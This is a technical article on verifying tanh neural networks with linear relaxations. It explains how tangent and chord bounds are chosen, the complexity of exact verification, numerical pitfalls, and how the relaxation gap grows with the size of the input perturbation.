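# How the tightness of linear relaxations of tanh depends on the size of the input perturbation

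## What it means to certify a tanh network with straight lines

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. Much of the work concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input it classifies correctly if changing each number in that input by up to a small amount never changes the label. This matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network's label changes. Testers can find such inputs, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist, because the set contains infinitely many inputs and a proof has to cover all of them.

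The usual way to certify a network built from the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is to replace the curve at each neuron with two straight lines, one below it and one above, and then reason about the lines. How well this works depends on how far each neuron's input can move.

### The network, the ball and the margin

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a feed-forward network as a composition of layers, each of which computes f(Wx + b). Here x is the list of numbers the layer receives, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and f is the activation function, a fixed function of one variable applied to each number in Wx + b. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, and the number that enters that neuron's activation function is its pre-activation. The last layer of a classifier normally has no activation function. It outputs one score for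 each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

The activation here is

tanh(y) = (e^y − e^−y) / (e^y + e^−y).

Tanh takes values strictly between −1 and 1, passes through zero at y = 0, and is symmetric about the origin, so tanh(−y) = −tanh(y). Its slope at y is 1 − tanh²(y), which is exactly 1 at zero, about 0.42 at y = 1, 0.07 at y = 2 and 0.01 at y = 3. The curve is therefore close to the line through the origin with slope 1 when y is near zero, and nearly flat in the tails. The slope rises until y = 0 and falls afterwards, so the curve is convex left of zero, where a chord between two of its points lies above it, and concave right of zero, where the chord lies below.

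If each coordinate of an input x₀ may change by at most a perturbation radius ε, independently of the others, the allowed inputs form a box around x₀ called the ℓ∞ ball. Other balls are possible, such as the ℓ₂ ball, which limits Euclidean distance, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the type of ball.

The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, take the smallest margin over all rivals, so that one number covers every possible misclassification. The network is robust on the ball exactly when this number is positive at every point in the ball.

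The true radius is the supremum of the ε for which that holds. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CROWN method, calls this the minimum adversarial distortion. It is the distance to the nearest misclassified input, and so also the largest radius that any method could certify. A certified radius is the largest ε for which a particular method completes its proof. It depends on the network, the input and the method, and it can never exceed the true radius. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how most verifiers find it by binary search. They attempt the proof at a candidate ε, then try a larger ε if it succeeds and a smaller one if it fails.

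### Why exact answers are expensive

Because the ℓ∞ ball is a box, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes certification as the reachability question of whether any input in the box leads to an output in the region where the decision is wrong. For networks that use ReLU, the activation max(0, y), this question is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample takes little time to check, but every known algorithm for finding one needs, in the worst case, time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Proving that no counterexample exists, the complementary problem, is coNP-complete.

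Bollig gives a readable proof of the hardness. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, and the network's inputs stand for truth values, 0 or 1. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is true and 0 when none is, so one neuron evaluates one clause and the output layer counts the clauses that hold. For a negated variable, 1 − r replaces r. A second expression, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, equals zero only at r = 0 and r = 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out fractional inputs. The count can then reach the total number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is a standard NP-complete problem.

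The other half of the claim, that the problem is no harder than NP, rested for some years on a faulty argument. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the early proofs guessed a real-valued input without limiting how many digits it might need. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs the argument by guessing whether each ReLU is on or off instead. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. For ReLU networks, the difficulty therefore comes from the number of patterns, which can be up to 2ⁿ for n neurons.

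Restricting the architecture does not make the problem much easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, and Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easier. Still, according to the CROWN paper, Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours to find the minimum distortion for one input of a ReLU network with 300 neurons.

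Tanh has no linear pieces, so it lacks even the on-off patterns. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They proved that verifying such networks exactly is equivalent to a problem of Alfred Tarski's that has been open since the 1950s. The problem is whether an algorithm exists that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Because the proof is about networks that may mix these activations, it does not by itself settle the case of tanh alone.

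Allowing a small tolerance for error makes the problem decidable, but it remains computationally hard. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the verifier must distinguish networks that come within δ of the forbidden region from those that stay more than 2δ away, and may give any answer in between. For tanh, this version is NP-complete already at width six.

### Two lines per neuron

If every activation were the identity function, the reachability question would be a linear program and solvable in polynomial time, another result that Bollig includes. Linear relaxation gets most of that benefit for a curved network. Suppose the pre-activation y of a neuron provably lies in an interval [l, u]. Choose two lines such that

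a_L·y + b_L ≤ tanh(y) ≤ a_U·y + b_U for every y in [l, u].

The lines may cross the curve outside the interval, but the bounds still hold because y stays inside it. The slopes and offsets differ from neuron to neuron, and choosing them takes some care around the inflection point at zero.

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant. To bound it from below, replace each tanh that has a positive weight by its lower line and each tanh that has a negative weight by its upper line. What remains is linear in the pre-activations of that layer, and these are linear in the activations of the layer before. Repeating the step back to the input (back-substitution) works because a linear function of linear functions is again linear. The outcome is a single inequality,

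margin(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the ball,

where the list a holds one coefficient for each input coordinate.

The minimum of the right-hand side needs no search. The coordinates of a box move independently, so the worst case pushes coordinate i down by ε if aᵢ is positive and up by ε if aᵢ is negative. Either way the cost is ε|aᵢ|. Summing over the coordinates gives the closed form

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁,

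where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If this number is positive for every rival class, the proof at this ε is complete. For a ball in another norm, the CROWN paper replaces ‖a‖₁ by the dual norm; for the ℓ₂ ball that is the Euclidean length of a.

Several line segments on each side would enclose the curve more closely, but the 2022 paper of Zhang and colleagues explains that the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) notes that with exactly two linear constraints per neuron, back-substitution yields, under mild conditions, the same bound as a general linear-programming solver, and is far faster. The CROWN paper claims that its method takes about one minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.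 Reluplex took several hours for 300 neurons, but the comparison somewhat favors CROWN, because Reluplex computed the exact distortion and CROWN only a lower bound on it.

The approach is still used in the verifier α,β-CROWN, a descendant of the 2018 method that also handles tanh, which won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The verifier combines linear bounds with other techniques, mainly splitting hard cases into smaller ones, so its win is not evidence for the plain two-line method alone.

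### What a proof is worth, and what a failed proof means

A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false. The two-line method is sound because, for every input in the ball, the true margin is at least the linear bound, which is at least its minimum over the ball. If that minimum is positive, no input in the ball can change the answer, however loose the lines are. Loose lines can still prevent the verifier from proving that the answer stays the same when it does.

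Certification fails when the minimum comes out at or below zero. Either a real adversarial input exists, or the lines lie so far from the curve that the bound has dropped below zero while the true margin has not. The calculation cannot distinguish these cases, so a failed proof does not mean the network is unsafe. Kern and colleagues accordingly call the relaxation "sound but incomplete".

A small network in the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues has two inputs, each ranging over [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons with an S-shaped activation. One choice of lines puts the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves that the answer never changes. Another choice, just as valid, puts it between −0.079 and 6.073, which can't prove this because the lower bound is negative. Since the first calculation shows that the network is safe, the second fails only because of the lines chosen.

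The same applies to a certified radius. The binary search lowers ε after each failed attempt, whatever the reason for the failure, so a small certified radius may result from a fragile network or a loose relaxation.

The competition's scoring reflects how differently the field treats the two kinds of error. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer, such as a false certificate, loses 150. Ladner and colleagues point out a gap in this notion of soundness: many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, whereas networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. When the margin is very close to zero, a certificate may therefore hold for the idealised network but leave some doubt about the program that runs.

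### From ε to an interval

The lines depend on [l, u], and [l, u] depends on ε. At the first layer this dependence is exact. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b has the pre-activation w·x + b, which is already linear in the input, so the closed form above applies directly, once from below and once from above:

l = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁
u = w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖₁

The interval is centred on the neuron's unperturbed value and has width 2ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The neuron's value reaches each end of the interval at some corner of the box, so the interval is still exact.

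Suppose a neuron takes a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels as input, so it has 784 weights, and their mean absolute value is 0.05. The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so the interval is 78.4ε wide. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ε = 0.01 is one per cent of the range and hardly visible, but it already gives an interval 0.78 wide because, in the worst case, all 784 changes push the sum in the same direction.

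If the unperturbed value is zero, the interval runs from −0.39 to 0.39. The slope of tanh stays between 0.86 and 1 there, so a straight line can follow the curve fairly well. At ε = 0.1 the interval runs from −3.92 to 3.92, and the slope falls from 1 in the middle to below 0.002 at the ends, so no straight line can follow the curve closely across the interval.

The width depends heavily on the choice of ball. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it is 2ε times the Euclidean length of w. If all 784 weights have absolute value 0.05, that length is 1.4 and the width is 2.8ε, smaller than under the ℓ∞ norm by a factor of 28.

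Neurons in deeper layers have no such exact formula, so the verifier bounds their pre-activations by applying the same line-based procedure to the layers before them. Slack from earlier neurons therefore widens the intervals of later ones.

A wider interval makes the lines looser, and looser lines usually give a smaller certified radius. The question is how fast the radius shrinks for tanh and how much of the loss better lines can recover.

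## Drawing the two lines for a tanh neuron

CROWN (Zhang et al.) chooses the two lines for a tanh neuron based on where its interval [l, u] lies relative to zero, the curve's inflection point.

Because tanh(y) = −tanh(−y), if αy + β is a valid upper line on the mirrored interval [−u, −l], then αy − β is a valid lower line on [l, u]. Every statement below about upper lines therefore has a corresponding statement about lower lines.

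### Intervals on one side of zero

If l ≥ 0, tanh is concave on all of [l, u], so CROWN uses the chord as the lower line and the tangent at any point d in [l, u] as the upper line.

The tangent is valid because the slope of tanh falls as y increases. The curve is flatter than the tangent to the right of d and steeper to the left, so it lies below the tangent on both sides. The chord is valid because the curve is concave here.

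The chord is also the best lower line here. Any lower line must be on or below the curve at l and u, so it is on or below the chord everywhere between them. The only choice is in the upper line, where each d gives a different valid tangent.

If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex and the roles swap, with the chord above and a tangent below.

### Intervals that contain zero

When l < 0 < u, the chord may cross the curve, and some tangents do too. CROWN's upper line starts at the left endpoint (l, tanh l) and touches the curve at a point d ≥ 0. The slope from the endpoint to the touching point must equal the slope of the curve there:

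(tanh d − tanh l) / (d − l) = 1 − tanh² d.

This equation has no closed-form solution, so Zhang and colleagues find d by binary search. If d ≥ u, the upper line is the chord instead. Similarly, the lower line passes through the right endpoint and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0. If that d ≤ l, the lower line is the chord.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove for S-shaped functions in general that exactly one such d exists. For tanh a short version of the argument is enough. Draw the tangent at a point t and let T(t) be its height above the left end of the interval, at y = l:

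T(t) = tanh t − (t − l)(1 − tanh² t).

The derivative of T is 2(t − l) · tanh t · (1 − tanh² t), which is negative for t between l and 0 and positive for t > 0. So T starts at tanh l when t = l, falls until t = 0, and then rises towards 1. It therefore returns to tanh l exactly once, at t = d.

The same function shows that the line is valid. Let q(t) be the slope of the straight line from the left endpoint to the point (t, tanh t). Its derivative works out as

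q′(t) = (tanh l − T(t)) / (t − l)²,

which is positive before d and negative after it. So q rises until d and falls afterwards. A line with slope α through the left endpoint stays above the curve on the interval exactly when α is at least q(y) for every y in it, and the lowest such line has α equal to the largest value of q. If d lies inside the interval, that value is q(d), which gives the tangent. If d lies at or beyond u, then q is still rising at u, and its largest value is q(u), which gives the chord. The tangent that touches beyond u would also be valid, only higher than necessary.

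The touching point moves slowly to the right as the left endpoint l moves away from zero. It is about 0.24 for l = −0.5, 0.46 for l = −1, 0.77 for l = −2 and 1.11 for l = −4.

### The interval from −1 to 1

At the left endpoint tanh(−1) = −0.7616, so the equation for d becomes

(tanh d + 0.7616) / (d + 1) = 1 − tanh² d.

At d = 0.4 the left side is 0.815 and the right side is 0.856, so the tangent is too steep. At d = 0.5 the values are 0.816 and 0.786, so the tangent is too flat. The solution is d = 0.4583, where tanh d = 0.4287 and both sides equal 0.8162.

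The line has to pass through (−1, −0.7616), so its intercept is 0.8162 − 0.7616 = 0.0546. The interval is symmetric, so the lower line has the same slope and the opposite intercept:

0.8162y − 0.0546 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.8162y + 0.0546 for every y in [−1, 1].

The two lines are parallel, with a gap of 0.109. Interval bounds, the two horizontal lines at ±0.7616, have a gap of 1.523 on the same interval. They only limit the output to a fixed range, while the sloped lines also capture its rise with the input.

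### Lines given by their slope

It is often more convenient to start from a slope α between 0 and 1 and then work out how high the line has to sit. Tanh has slope α where 1 − tanh²(y) = α, that is, where tanh(y) = ±√(1 − α). This happens at two points,

y = ±artanh √(1 − α),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The tangent at the positive point has the intercept

β = √(1 − α) − α · artanh √(1 − α),

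and the tangent at the negative point has the intercept −β. With α = 0.8162 the touching point is 0.4583 and β is 0.0546, as in the example.

Writing arctan instead of artanh is an easy mistake, and it makes the line invalid. For α = 0.5, the correct touching point is 0.881 and the intercept is 0.266. Arctan gives a point of 0.615 and an intercept of 0.240, so the line cuts through the curve.

The formula assumes that the touching point lies in the interval and that the tangent is not below the curve at the left endpoint. Kern and colleagues use a definition that needs neither condition. For any slope α, they set the intercept of the upper line to the largest value of tanh(y) − αy on [l, u], which is the smallest intercept that keeps the line on or above the curve. The maximum can occur only at l, at u or at one of the two points where tanh has slope α, so the calculation compares at most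 four numbers.

Every slope therefore gives a valid upper line, but Kern and colleagues search only the slopes that occur on the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the curve over the interval. For any slope outside that range, another valid line is lower throughout the interior of the interval. When the interval contains zero and d lies inside it, the upper edge for tanh is the straight segment from the left endpoint to d, followed by the curve from d to u. The useful upper lines are then the tangents at points from d to u. On [−1, 1], their slopes run from 0.420 to 0.816, and CROWN uses the steepest. If d lies at or beyond u, the upper edge is the chord, which is then the only useful upper line.

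### Checking a proposed line

Finding a line may take a search, but a proposed upper line αy + β on [l, u] can be checked with at most four evaluations of the difference αy + β − tanh(y). This difference is smooth, so its minimum on the interval is either at an endpoint or where its derivative is zero, which is where tanh has slope α. For 0 < α ≤ 1, those points are ±artanh √(1 − α). The line is valid on the entire interval if the difference is at least zero at l, at u, and at whichever of these points lie in the interval. If α > 1 or α ≤ 0, tanh never has slope α, so checking the two endpoints is enough.

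For an upper line, one can leave out the negative point, because tanh is convex there and the line minus the curve has a local maximum rather than a minimum.

Zhong and colleagues built a cryptographic system, PANDA, around this check. It produces zero-knowledge proofs, with which the owner of a network can convince an outsider that the network is robust at some input without revealing its weights. The owner searches for the lines outside the proof and proves only that they pass the check. One complication is that stating whether a point of equal slope lies inside [l, u] would leak information about the interval, and through it about the weights. They therefore replace the case distinction by conditions that take the same form wherever the points lie. For an upper line, with z the positive point of equal slope and h the proposed line, one condition is

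(u − z)(h(z) − tanh z) ≥ 0.

If z is smaller than u, the modified check requires the line to be on or above the curve at z. If z is larger than u, it requires the line to be on or below the curve at z, although a line can be valid on [l, u] without meeting this condition. The check therefore rejects some valid lines, but Zhong and colleagues prove that it accepts all of CROWN's.

### Rounding and stopping early

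A computer finds d only approximately, and an error in the wrong direction makes the line cut the curve. Which direction is wrong depends on how the program builds the line.

One way to draw the upper line is to use the tangent at an approximate value of d. If 0.4583 is rounded down to 0.458, the line passes 0.0003 below the curve at y = −1, so it is not a valid upper line. Rounding up to 0.459 gives a valid one. In general, the tangent at a positive point t is on or above the curve at the left endpoint l when T(t) ≥ tanh l, which holds for t ≥ d and fails for 0 < t < d.

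CROWN's formulas instead take the slope of the curve at the approximate d and draw a line with that slope through the left endpoint. This reverses the safe direction: with 0.458 the line is slightly too steep and stays above the curve, but with 0.459 it is slightly too flat and passes about 0.0007 below the curve near the touching point. A binary search keeps one value below d and one above it, so the program can stop at any time if it uses the value on the safe side for its formula.

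Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, avoid the problem with an iteration that approaches d only from above. It starts at t = u. Each step computes the slope q(t) of the line from the left endpoint to the current point and moves to the positive point at which the curve has that slope:

new t = artanh √(1 − q(t)).

On [−1, 1] the successive values are 1, 0.534, 0.4602 and 0.4583. Every value stays above d, so the program can stop after any number of steps and the tangent drawn there will be sound, though slightly less tight. The values converge quickly because q has its maximum at d and barely changes near it.

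Tanh also offers a safe touching point that needs no search. The tangent at |l|/2 is always a valid upper line when l is negative. To see this, write s = |l|/2 and t = tanh s. The requirement that the tangent clear the left endpoint then becomes

t(3 + t²) / (1 − t⁴) ≥ 3 · artanh t.

As power series, the left side is 3t + t³ + 3t⁵ + t⁷ + … and the right side is 3t + t³ + (3/5)t⁵ + (3/7)t⁷ + …. Each coefficient on the left is at least as large as its counterpart on the right, so the inequality holds, and d is therefore always smaller than |l|/2. The estimate |l|/2 is good for narrow intervals. For l = −0.5 it gives 0.25, and the exact value is 0.244.

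Even with d on the safe side, computing the lines can fail numerically. Zhang and colleagues write a line as α(y + β), so finding β requires dividing by the slope α. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(y) rounds to 1 once y exceeds about 9, so the computed slope 1 − tanh²(y) is exactly zero and the division fails. They advise computing the product αβ directly when α is close to zero. When l and u nearly coincide, the chord's slope is the quotient of two small differences and loses most of its digits. If l and u are equal, Zhong and colleagues use the tangent at that point for both lines.

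An implementation can guard against most of these errors by keeping the computed slope α, whatever its error, and recomputing the intercept as the largest value of tanh(y) − αy at the four candidate points. It then raises the intercept by slightly more than the rounding error of that calculation. With this safeguard, an error in the slope only makes the line less tight. A small error in a point of equal slope also has little effect, because tanh(y) − αy is flat there and its value changes only to second order.

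Henriksen and Lomuscio state that their verifier, VeriNet, is not sound for floating-point arithmetic, whereas the earlier DeepPoly is, but they knew of no case in the literature where this had mattered for robustness verification. PANDA has a related weakness. It works with rounded integers and tables of function values, and it proves only that the rounded constraints hold, which does not guarantee that the original network is robust. For a tanh network of four layers with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhong and colleagues measured a drift of 6.33 per cent between PANDA's calculation and CROWN's, against about 0.01 per cent for a ReLU network of the same size. PANDA still verified every claim in their tests that CROWN had verified.

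### Choosing among the valid tangents

For l ≥ 0, the CROWN paper allows a tangent at any point of the interval. Zhong and colleagues use the midpoint m = (l + u)/2, which gives the upper line with the least area between it and the curve. The area under a straight line over [l, u] is the length of the interval times the line's height at m, so minimising the area means making the line as low as possible at m. No upper line can be lower than tanh(m) there, and the tangent at m has exactly that height.

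Henriksen and Lomuscio extend the least-area rule to intervals that contain zero. If the chord is a valid upper line, they use it. Otherwise they use the tangent at m if it lies on or above the curve at the left endpoint, and CROWN's tangent through the left endpoint if it does not. So when d lies inside the interval, the line is tangent to the curve at d or m, whichever is further right.

CROWN's upper line is thus the least-area line only when m is no larger than d. This holds on every symmetric interval, where m is zero, but fails whenever u is at least 2|l|, because d is always below |l|/2. On [0, 2], the midpoint tangent lies 0.22 above the curve at the right end. On [−0.001, 2], CROWN's rule forces the line through the left endpoint, so its slope is almost exactly 1 and it lies 1.04 above the curve at the right end. Moving the left endpoint by 0.001 makes CROWN's upper line nearly five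 times as loose at the right end, while the least-area line hardly changes.

Wu and Zhang, in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*, prefer a tangent parallel to the chord. Their tool, DeepCert, compares the slope k of the chord with the slopes of the curve at the two endpoints:

- If the curve is flatter than the chord at l and steeper at u, the chord is the upper line and the tangent of slope k is the lower line.
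- If the curve is steeper than the chord at l and flatter at u, the chord is the lower line and the tangent of slope k is the upper line.
- If the curve is flatter than the chord at both ends, the chord crosses the curve, and DeepCert uses CROWN's two tangents through the endpoints.

The curve cannot be steeper than the chord at both ends. The slope of tanh rises and then falls, so on any interval it is smallest at an endpoint. If both endpoint slopes exceeded the chord's slope k, the slope would exceed k everywhere, which is impossible because k is the average slope over the interval.

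When one line is the chord, the parallel rule minimises the largest gap between the two lines. Suppose the chord is the lower line and the parallel tangent touches the curve at some point. Any other upper line must be at least as high as the curve at that point, so its gap from the chord there is at least the constant gap between the parallel lines. The midpoint tangent instead minimises the average gap.

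The interval [−0.5, 2] shows the difference. The lower line is the chord under every rule, 0.570y − 0.177, because the lower tangent through the right endpoint would touch at −0.77, outside the interval. Only the upper line varies:

| Rule for the upper line | Touches at | Upper line | Gap at −0.5 | Gap at 2 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the left endpoint (CROWN) | 0.244 | 0.943y + 0.009 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.465 |
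| Midpoint, here also least area | 0.750 | 0.597y + 0.188 | 0.352 | 0.417 | 0.384 |
| Parallel to the chord (DeepCert) | 0.785 | 0.570y + 0.208 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

The midpoint and parallel lines are almost the same, and both leave about a sixth less area than CROWN's. Wu and Zhang describe their approximation as the tightest of those they compare in such cases. This is true of the area but not of every point, because CROWN's line is lower than the parallel one to the left of y = 0.53. If the inputs with the smallest margin put the neuron in that part of its interval, CROWN's line may give the better bound despite its larger area. The line that leaves the least area for a single neuron may therefore not necessarily give the largest certified radius.

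### Lines for functions without a formula

The constructions above work because tanh has one inflection point and a slope that is easy to invert. For functions that lack these properties, *LinSyn*, by Paulsen and Wang, describes a method that needs only the function's definition. To find an upper line, the method evaluates the function at evenly spaced points and uses linear programming to find the line with the least area beneath it that stays above the function at all of them. The line may still cut the function between two sample points, so a numerical optimiser estimates the largest violation and the method shifts the line up accordingly. It then uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, to check the line over the whole interval, and adjusts the line if the check fails. Computing a pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

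For a plain tanh neuron, the four-point check can replace the solver and takes almost no computation. LinSyn becomes useful when tanh is part of a larger expression. In LSTM networks, which process sequences such as text, a typical unit multiplies the sigmoid of one number by the tanh of another, so the bounds are planes over a rectangle instead of lines over an interval. LinSyn bounds the whole product at once, which avoids the slack added at each step when a verifier bounds the two factors separately and then bounds their product.

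## How the gap grows as the interval widens

On [−0.25, 0.25], the best two lines for tanh are 0.0025 apart. On [−4, 4], which is sixteen times as wide, they are 0.825 apart, more than three hundred times as far. The gap does not grow as a single power of the width, because it also depends on which part of the curve the interval covers.

When the two lines are parallel, the gap is the same everywhere. Otherwise it varies across the interval, so comparing relaxations requires a single summary number. Shi and colleagues and Kern and colleagues both use the area between the lines, the integral of the gap from l to u. Dividing the area by the width w = u − l gives the average gap, which for straight lines equals the gap at the midpoint. Such measures are computed for each neuron separately, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2022 that each was superior only on particular networks. They still accurately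 describe how one neuron responds to a wider interval.

### The best lines never improve when the interval widens

The least achievable area between two lines that enclose tanh never shrinks as an interval grows. Two lines that enclose tanh on [l, u] also enclose it on any smaller interval inside [l, u]. The area between them on the smaller interval is at most their area on [l, u], because the gap is never negative and the integral is over a shorter interval. The least area for the smaller interval is therefore at most the least area for [l, u]. The same argument works for the largest gap.

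Verifiers that split a problem into pieces depend on being able to reuse the whole domain's bounds on each piece. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) recommends computing expensive bounds once, for the whole domain, because they remain "trivially valid" on every part of it.

The average gap, however, can fall as the interval widens. On [−4, 8] the least-area lines enclose an area of 14.0, an average gap of 1.17. On [−4, 20] they enclose 25.7, but the interval is twice as long, so the average gap is only 1.07. The lines for the wider interval are no tighter anywhere on [−4, 8]. The average falls because the gap is smaller on the added stretch than on the rest.

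### A fixed rule can do worse on a smaller interval

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) states that a smaller input interval gives tighter relaxation bounds. This is true of the best possible lines, but verifiers usually choose their lines by a rule that may not produce the best ones.

CROWN's rule for tanh can give a looser relaxation on a smaller interval. On [−4, 6], its two lines enclose an area of 10.4, which is the least possible. If the left endpoint moves to −0.5, the rule draws the upper line through the new endpoint, where the curve is steep, and the line reaches 5.67 at y = 6. The enclosed area rises to 15.2, although the interval is 35% shorter. The lines from [−4, 6] would enclose an area of 7.9 on the smaller interval, where the least possible area is 4.7.

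| Interval | Area by CROWN's rule | Least achievable area |
|---|---|---|
| [−4, 6] | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| [−0.5, 6] | 15.2 | 4.7 |

Current software such as α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN that tunes its lines by gradient steps, has a similar problem. Kern and colleagues show a tanh interval on which α-CROWN's initial lines enclose an area of 7.48, while those of their own method enclose 4.54.

A rule that always picks the least-area lines can't fail this way, but it can still give a worse range for the neuron's output when the interval shrinks. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives a counterexample with a single ReLU neuron. On [−3, 2], CROWN's lower line for ReLU is the constant 0, so the lower bound on the output is 0. On [−1, 2], the rule switches to the line y, and the lower bound drops to −1, although the interval is smaller and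 ReLU is never negative. The area between the lines still shrinks, from 5 to 1.5.

With tanh, too, narrowing the input interval can shrink the area of the relaxation but worsen the upper bound on the output. On [0, 4], the least-area upper line is the tangent at 2, which reaches 1.11 at the right end, and the relaxation has an area of 1.86. On [0, 2], the line is the tangent at 1, which reaches 1.18, and the area is 0.56.

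These reversals can't continue as the interval shrinks to a point. Suppose each line touches the curve somewhere in the interval and has a slope between 0 and 1, as CROWN's lines for tanh do. The slope of tanh also lies between 0 and 1, so each line moves away from the curve by at most one unit per unit of y, and the gap is at most 2w. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems* similarly proves that, for whole ReLU networks, the width of CROWN's output bounds is at most a constant times the width of the input box.

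The rest of this section uses the best lines, so that the numbers describe tanh rather than the weaknesses of a rule.

### On one side of zero, the gap grows with the square of the width

When l ≥ 0, tanh is concave on the interval, so the lower line is the chord. The upper line parallel to the chord touches the curve where the curve is furthest above the chord, so the gap between the lines equals the distance there.

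The standard error formula for linear interpolation gives the distance at any y in the interval:

tanh(y) − chord(y) = ½ · |tanh″(z)| · (y − l)(u − y) for some z between l and u.

Here tanh″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. The product (y − l)(u − y) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4. If M is the largest value of |tanh″| on the interval, then

gap ≤ M · w²/8.

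For tanh, |tanh″(y)| = 2t(1 − t²), where t = |tanh y|. This peaks at 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770, when t = 1/√3 (y ≈ ±0.66). The gap is therefore at most 0.0962w² on any interval of width w that lies on one side of zero.

When the interval is narrow, |tanh″| hardly changes across it, and the gap is close to |tanh″(m)| · w²/8, with m the midpoint. Three intervals centred at 1 show how long this estimate holds:

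| Interval | Width | Gap | Estimate from the midpoint | Limit 0.0962w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.75, 1.25] | 0.5 | 0.0199 | 0.0200 | 0.0241 |
| [0.5, 1.5] | 1 | 0.0784 | 0.0800 | 0.0962 |
| [0, 2] | 2 | 0.283 | 0.320 | 0.385 |

Doubling the width from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the gap by 3.9, close to the factor of 4 expected if the gap grew with the square of the width. Doubling the width again, to 2, multiplies the gap by 3.6. The gap can't keep growing with the square of the width, because tanh rises by less than 1 on one side of zero and the gap can't exceed that rise.

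If the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint instead of the parallel one, the average gap has an exact formula. It is tanh(m) minus the mean of tanh(l) and tanh(u), and the addition formula for tanh turns this into

average gap = T(1 − T²)s² / (1 − T²s²), where T = tanh(m) and s = tanh(w/2).

For [0, 2] this gives 0.280, slightly less than the 0.283 for the parallel lines. The factor T(1 − T²) equals half of |tanh″(m)| and depends only on the interval's position. The width w enters through s, which is close to w/2 for narrow intervals and levels off at 1 for wide ones.

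The results carry over to the sigmoid function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^−y), for which *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same chord-and-tangent construction. Since tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1, the gap for sigmoid on [l, u] is half the gap for tanh on [l/2, u/2]. On a narrow interval away from zero, the gap for sigmoid is therefore at most about 0.0120w², an eighth of the 0.0962w² limit for tanh. This advantage comes from the scaling of the function. Rewriting a tanh network with sigmoids doubles the weights on both sides of each neuron, which makes the slack the same as before.

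### Around zero, the gap first grows with the cube

At y = 0 the second derivative of tanh is zero, so a line fits the curve unusually well there. For small y,

tanh(y) ≈ y − y³/3.

On a symmetric interval [−r, r], the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some d > 0. For the cubic y − y³/3, a tangent at d meets the curve again at exactly −2d, so d = r/2. The slope there is 1 − r²/4, and the tangent crosses the vertical axis at height

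(d − d³/3) − d(1 − d²) = 2d³/3 = r³/12.

By symmetry, the lower line has the same slope and crosses the vertical axis at −r³/12. The vertical gap between the lines is therefore about r³/6, or w³/48 for an interval of width w.

| Half-width r | Gap | Estimate r³/6 | Gap between horizontal lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | 0.0185 | 0.0208 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.167 | 1.52 |
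| 2 | 0.398 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 10.7 | 2.00 |

The half-width doubles with each row of the table, so cubic growth would multiply the gap by 8 each time. The actual factors are 7.3, 5.9, 3.6 and 2.1, so the growth is nearly cubic for the narrowest intervals and roughly linear for the widest. By r = 1, the estimate r³/6 is more than 50 per cent too high.

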